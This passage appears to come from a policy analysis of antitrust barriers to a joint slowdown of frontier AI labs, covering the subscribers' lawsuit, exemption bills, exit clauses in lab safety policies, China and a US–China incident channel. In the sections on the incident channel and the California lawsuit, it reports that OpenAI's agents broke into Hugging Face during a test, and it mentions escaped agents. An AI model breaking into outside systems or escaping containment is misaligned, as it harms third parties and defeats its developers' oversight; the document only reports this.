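| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | Lawful, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause stays lawful only if the company decides on it independently. OpenAI's two-week pause in August meets this condition because it followed from the company's own policy and tests. If OpenAI's chief executive had first called a rival and received a promise to match the pause, the same pause could have been part of an agreement.

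With a shared auditor, each lab contracts with the auditor rather than with its competitors. Each lab promises to pause when another lab's model fails, and it does so because the others make the same promise. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the separate contracts rest on an understanding among the competitors. Objective tests and an auditor with no discretion would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. An embedded evaluator creates much less antitrust risk if it only reports what it finds at each lab than if its report obliges a rival to stop.

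A legal requirement protects the labs only if it is binding. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. So neither the White House Accord nor a request from an official would be enough to make a joint pause legal. A lab that complies with such a request on its own, however, has not made an agreement with a competitor.

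A deeper problem, Felstead notes, is that the features that would make a pause hold would also prove that an agreement exists. Labs are more likely to keep to a pause if they commit to it, notify one another of failed tests, let someone verify compliance and penalize cheating. In the repeated game, these measures let a lab find out about a defection before it does too much harm, but a plaintiff could also use the contract, the notices and the inspection reports in court to show who agreed to what. Labs can reduce the legal risk by leaving these measures out, but then each has less reason to trust the others.

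In its charter, a statement of founding principles, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) writes that a promise only to stop competing is arguably a unilateral act. But assisting the other project would presumably require its consent, and OpenAI expects to make "case-by-case agreements", so the promise could become an unlawful restraint.

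### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow development, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition.

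The plaintiffs also use "Pacing the Frontier", the July staff petition, as evidence that the coordination began earlier. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that the labs may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

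The companies did not immediately comment, and it is unclear whether they have since answered the complaint. No ruling was known by early December. Their most obvious defence is that they never agreed. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without agreeing to a speed, a date or a model to delay. That is less than the distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*. Section 1 does not cover an invitation that nobody accepts, though the FTC can challenge one under its own statute.

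The plaintiffs have more evidence than four public statements. Three days before the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That shows contact among three of the four defendants, but the labs can reply that they were discussing standards. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' messages, which would be much better evidence of what the labs discussed.

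The labs could also argue that no one has lost anything. Subscribers must show an injury to win damages, but the companies released stronger models throughout the autumn, and the available measurements show no clear slowdown. Evidence suggesting that the labs did not act on their September promises would therefore help them against a damages claim. It would help less against a request for an injunction, because the plaintiffs would need to show only a threatened loss.

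A third defence protects joint petitioning of government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, even if the railroads intended to harm a competitor. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they all develop frontier models. "Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the government.

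This immunity protects a request for government action but does not extend to a private restraint that accompanies the request. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised the lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se even though they were trying to influence a government. Labs that jointly withheld models until Congress passed a law would face the same problem.

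The planned standards body would not get antitrust immunity just because governments might later adopt its rules. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private association's meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many governments adopted that code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to give the vote the immunity that covers petitioning the government.

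The suit's claim that the labs had agreed on a slowdown by 12 September looks weak. The suit could still discourage them from agreeing on one later, because their lawyers now know that subscribers are ready to sue within a week.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government need not take part in talks between labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune, Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but could start the work before any exemption or new law existed.

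Both may be right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. Labs can share test methods and warn one another about jailbreaks at fairly low antitrust risk, and they have done so for years. An agreement on the pace of development is far riskier. A waiver for conversations would not cover such an agreement, and an agency cannot waive private plaintiffs' right to sue under the Sherman Act. Only Congress can remove that right, either directly or through a law that lets the executive branch grant protection.

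FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the labs want to coordinate until a law limiting their pace takes effect, but they would not need the exemption after that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration called "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

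In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

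The experts disagreed about whether existing law can handle such an agreement. One thought the rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this would invite agencies and courts to weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefits, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are more useful as arguments than as a measure of opinion.

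### Legal routes open now

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Five routes already exist, and the protection they offer differs considerably.

| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Protection against private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | They could explain how the agencies would judge one | None |
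| Business review letter | Yes, if the Justice Department approves the plan | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not | Partial, for joint research and testing |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | No | Full, for sharing cyber threat information |
| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Possibly | A defence for actions within the agreement |

The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for some collaborations, such as those whose participants together had no more than 20% of a market. The leading labs would probably exceed that share, and the zones did not cover conduct illegal per se. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance on 23 February 2026. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market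 think tank, asked them to create a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity work. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

Companies can request a business review letter by describing a specific plan to the Justice Department, which then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This process would suit a pause with a written trigger and end date. However, the department can change its mind, and a favourable letter does not stop the FTC, the states or subscribers from bringing a case. A lab would also have to disclose its plan to an administration that has already shown it dislikes the idea.

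The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can limit damages to the actual loss, or $120 million instead of $360 million in the subscription example. Joint tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets, distributes or provides its products. Felstead concludes that the act may not cover pauses and suggests that Congress add a narrow, time-limited exception for them.

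The same act protects organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. A body controlled by three labs might not meet that test. Even if it did, the act would protect the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. The exemption would probably cover a warning that hackers are using a particular flaw, and it might cover some warnings about attacks on AI models. It does not let companies agree to delay a release. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress then revived it for a short period. It is unclear whether it was still in force in December 2026.

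The Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection available without a new law. If conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, the president can have officials negotiate a voluntary agreement with industry. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Officials then supervise the meetings and keep records. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

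A pause in training models with dangerous cyber capabilities might qualify, since the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A general slowdown would be harder to justify. The main obstacle is political, because the president would have to sponsor the kind of agreement his administration has criticised. Using the act this way would also give more influence over the labs to a government that has threatened Anthropic with another part of it.

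### Bills for a new exemption

An amendment and a bill in Congress would directly address coordinated delay. Representative Bob Latta offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in June, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) a month later. Neither had become law by early December.

The Senate bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they do so solely to reduce defined security risks. These include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval or have to wait for a reply. If sued, the companies would have to prove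 they acted in good faith. The attorney general could seek an injunction if the delay was likely to increase overall security risks.

This would remove much of the conflict that Felstead describes, because labs could write down and verify a pause without creating evidence of a crime. But the notices would be secret, so customers might not know that a pause existed. The bill explicitly bans using the exemption for price fixing, market division or boycotts, but that ban applies only to information sharing. For an agreement to delay models, the main safeguard is that its purpose must be exclusively security. A court might have trouble judging that purpose when the same delay protects the leader's position.

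The sponsors have said little about the provision on delay. The press release *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention delaying models. Google endorsed the bill in the release. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support legislation so that companies do not avoid legitimate security work for fear of antitrust suits. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier exemption that covered only sharing information and assistance.

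*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the final version will contain one.

### The European Union

An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on production and "technical development", which closely describes a joint pause. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. Public signals about future plans can sometimes contribute to a concerted practice, so the September posts might be riskier under EU law than under Section 1.

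EU law is more flexible about justification. In principle, any restrictive agreement can be exempt from the ban if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The labs would have to prove that they meet all four conditions. A short pause to fix a known flaw could meet them more easily than an open-ended limit on progress. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, with interest.

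## What pulls companies out, and what keeps them in

Antitrust law makes joint restraint risky, so most restraint in 2026 rested on policies that each lab wrote for itself. A lab can rewrite its own policy, and some labs have already specified in their policies how a rival's behaviour would change their obligations.

### Exit clauses in the safety policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. These policies now have some legal weight, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law leaves much of the content to the company, which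 can include an exit clause that lets it relax its safeguards without breaking its own rules.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

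The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the danger as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy in anticipation. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists three situations in which its duties depend on competitors:

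- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- **All competitors with such models are careful.** Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
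- **One competitor adopts a much better safeguard.** Anthropic will try to match it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a comparable cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further.

The list leaves out a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause. This is the most likely case, since OpenAI has matched Anthropic's models within months or weeks. One lab that refuses restraint can release the others from it, as in the repeated game.

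In April 2025, OpenAI added its exit clause, under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause soon drew criticism. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for an adjustment: OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it would not make severe harm meaningfully more likely overall, and keep its safeguards "more protective". The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An adjustment that led to a $5 billion cyberattack could therefore meet the third condition.

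OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has published that version or kept the clause.

Google has no separate exit clause, but it considers rivals whenever it decides whether a model open to misuse is safe enough to release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations". Google can also judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches what others do for similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company published this version in April without a press release, unlike the previous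 three.

Meta has no clause tied to a rival's release. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April, measures danger against what attackers could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's careless release does not change the baseline. But Meta loosened its policy in another way. In the 2025 version, a model at the "critical" level meant "Stop", and one at the "high" level meant "Do not release". Meta now allows itself to continue in both cases if it has adequate safeguards. However, it also made the levels easier to reach, because a model now only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than "uniquely enable" one.

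| Company | Text | What a rival can do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Catch up, or develop a highly capable model with weak safeguards | Continue without the delay it would otherwise owe |
| OpenAI | April 2025, under revision in August 2026 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, on four conditions |
| Google | April 2026 | Release a similar model with few safeguards | Treat its own release as adding little risk |
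| Meta | April 2026 | Nothing specified | Continue if its safeguards are adequate |

If every lab judges a release by the risk it adds to that of models already available, one careless release can lead the others to drop their safeguards. Suppose each lab will accept a release that adds up to two units of risk. A strong model with few safeguards would add ten, so all of them hold back. If one lab releases such a model anyway, a second such model adds perhaps one unit, because most attackers are already using the first. The second lab can now release its model with few safeguards too, and so can the third. The comparison is reasonable in a single case, because a lab achieves little by withholding what attackers can get elsewhere. It is easier to defend when the careless release is an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. A company that runs its own model can still repair its safeguards,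 but it has less reason to do so once its rivals have dropped theirs.

No lab is known to have invoked one of these clauses. The nearest test came in late April, when OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to the public while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic waited about six more weeks and then released Fable 5 with strict filters, so a rival's launch did not immediately end Anthropic's restraint. But GPT‑5.5 had safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a rival model without them.

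### Chinese and open-weight developers

No American policy binds the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to six months.

China's main handicap is a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of the country's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese labs have partly compensated by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or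 more if it completely loses access to chips abroad. If that is right, enforcing the rule could give American labs more room to slow down than any agreement among themselves.

The main dispute is over how much room companies have to slow down. In his September essay, Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. David Sacks and others cited the same danger to argue against slowing at all. Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having similar doubts.

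Followers copy published methods, learn which approaches work and distil stronger models by training on their answers, so they have less to copy if the leaders slow down. Amodei's limit assumes that followers would keep their speed, though he has conceded that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

A small model can combine the two views. Let L be the lead in months, and let a be the share of the followers' speed that comes from the leaders' progress. If the leaders slow down by some fraction, the followers slow down by a times that fraction. The longest delay the leaders can afford before they lose their lead is then

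L / (1 − a).

If a is zero, the limit is L, as Amodei argues. With a six-month lead, the limit is eight months if a quarter of the followers' speed comes from the leaders, and 12 months if half does. Gaining two years, the upper end of what Amodei hopes for, would require a share of three quarters. The limit does not depend on how sharply the leaders slow down, because a gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead.

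There is evidence that some of the followers' progress depends on copying the leaders. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and China objected to the claims (Associated Press, 2026). Even if the agencies are right, we don't know how much of those companies' progress depends on distillation. The share could also fall during a slowdown, since a follower that runs out of things to copy can do more research of its own. It would be rash to plan on a limit much longer than the lead itself.

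Restricting release may also help a lab keep its lead, because a model is harder to copy when few people can use it. Other developers can distil a model only if they can query it. Releasing a filtered version to the public removes some of that protection. A lab that wanted to slow down without losing its lead would therefore have a reason to restrict its best models as well, although this would keep useful tools from honest customers.

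### The US–China incident channel

Amodei's other answer is an agreement with China. According to ABC News, he ranked a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, as the most feasible, followed by joint rules for testing models before release and then a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

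The measures the US and Chinese governments agreed to in September fall short of the first of these. After a three-day summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, both sides announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that they used different terms, quoting the White House on "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

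Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the U.S.-China channel on 10 November as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue will also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether the talks planned for November took place.

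Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. One existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a few days, so a warning that took two days to arrange could come too late. The existing lines also lack people with the expertise to interpret an AI incident.

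A working channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not show either side how fast the other is training models, so it cannot make a mutual slowdown easier to verify. It could help with pacing only indirectly, because officials who have handled a few incidents together may find it easier to negotiate more difficult agreements.

### Share offerings and private money

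Investors who buy shares in Anthropic's planned offering at a valuation near the $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus will be betting on fast growth. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion because of its future profits, and a slowdown delays them all by a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, its value falls by about $182 billion. If the company slows down alone and also permanently loses a tenth of its business, the loss doubles to about $364 billion. Shareholders would therefore dislike any slowdown, but they would have good reason to prefer a joint one.

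A stock market listing may also help restraint a little. Listed companies publish regular accounts, so rivals could see whether Anthropic's spending on computing power kept rising after it promised to slow down. The accounts would not separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers unless Anthropic chose to, but they would be harder to fake than a blog post. The prospectus's warning about existential risks would also make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told safety might come before profit.

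By contrast, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It could raise that sum by selling roughly 2% of the company, so the delay did not leave it short of money for training. Private investors paying that price also expect growth. On the day of that report, OpenAI unveiled a personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent.

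The delay is still evidence that OpenAI would give something up for safety, or at least for the appearance of it. Its training pauses in August and September are better evidence of restraint in development.

### Staff who organise, resign or report

Because few people know how to train frontier models, labs cannot easily use money to offset pressure from their employees. So far, employees have most clearly influenced what companies say. After more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, the term spread from the petition to OpenAI's announcements in August and the title of Amodei's essay in September. ABC News reports that the chief executives called for a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity. The resignation may have hastened those calls, but the order of events does not prove it, and the labs were already discussing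 common standards.

There is less evidence that staff can change how a lab trains its models. OpenAI's executives reportedly brushed aside internal warnings, and the pause came only after the break-in.

Staff could also help expose a lab that secretly broke a shared limit, so that its rivals could respond sooner. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, and lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously. Meta promises to protect staff who report breaches in good faith. But in July, Anthropic narrowed one safeguard. It had promised to share its full risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but the change also means fewer people can notice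 if something important is missing.

### Lawsuits from both directions

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state blames inadequate safeguards for the attack on Hugging Face and calls the attack foreseeable. The damage came from a test, not a product, so such a suit bears mainly on how a lab contains and monitors its models during development. OpenAI's pauses came two and three months before the suit, so the suit cannot explain them. OpenAI may have expected to be sued, but there is no public evidence that this influenced its decision to pause.

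If California wins, every lab will have a stronger reason to secure its tests, whatever its rivals do. In the payoff table, liability lowers what a company gains by racing alone. It also makes an exit clause riskier to use. A lab that publicly lowered its safeguards because a rival did would give a future plaintiff a dated record of the decision.

The plaintiffs in the subscribers' September suit accuse four labs of agreeing to slow down. A lab that slows down alone has an answer to both suits, because it has taken more care, as California demands, and has not conspired with anyone. Together, the suits encourage individual companies to be careful but discourage the coordination that would protect a careful company from its rivals.

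### The state lawmakers' letter

Five state legislators asked for exactly that coordination in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 3 September 2026). They were the lead sponsors of the laws in New York, Illinois and California. They called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace legislation.

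The letter addresses the pace of development itself, so it is more ambitious than the White House Accord. But it sets no speed, deadline or penalty, and five legislators cannot protect the labs from federal antitrust law. Nine days later, Amodei proposed outside verification and limits on progress. His plan resembles the lawmakers' request, but he had his own reasons for it, and Anthropic had already linked a slowdown to verification back in June. By early December, no lab was known to have joined the kind of pacing framework the lawmakers described.

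The legislators have more power than the letter suggests. Illinois, for example, already requires an annual audit and could extend it to cover the pace of development. A lab that expects this has some reason to design a workable measure first.

### Customers and public opinion

Customers have done little to reward restraint. The Pentagon, the largest customer to act on a lab's limits, punished Anthropic for keeping them. Some buyers may choose a lab for its caution, but it is unclear whether this has changed any release date. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told ABC News that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether their flights arrive on time and have not crashed. But airline crashes are public, while a lab's customers may never learn of an accident inside the company.

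Public opinion has influenced the companies mainly through politics. Berkowitz reports that by mid-September data centres were unpopular, people were panicking about doom scenarios, and legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act. The midterm elections were 51 days away. This gives some support to the idea that the labs endorsed slower development partly to head off harsher rules.

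Public pressure also had limits. President Trump opposed slowing down, and two weeks later the White House produced an accord on audits that set no limit on the pace of development. Voters can demand that a lab test its models or admit inspectors and can see whether it has done so, but they can't see how fast it is training its next model. A lab under public pressure will therefore find it easier to offer audits than to slow down.
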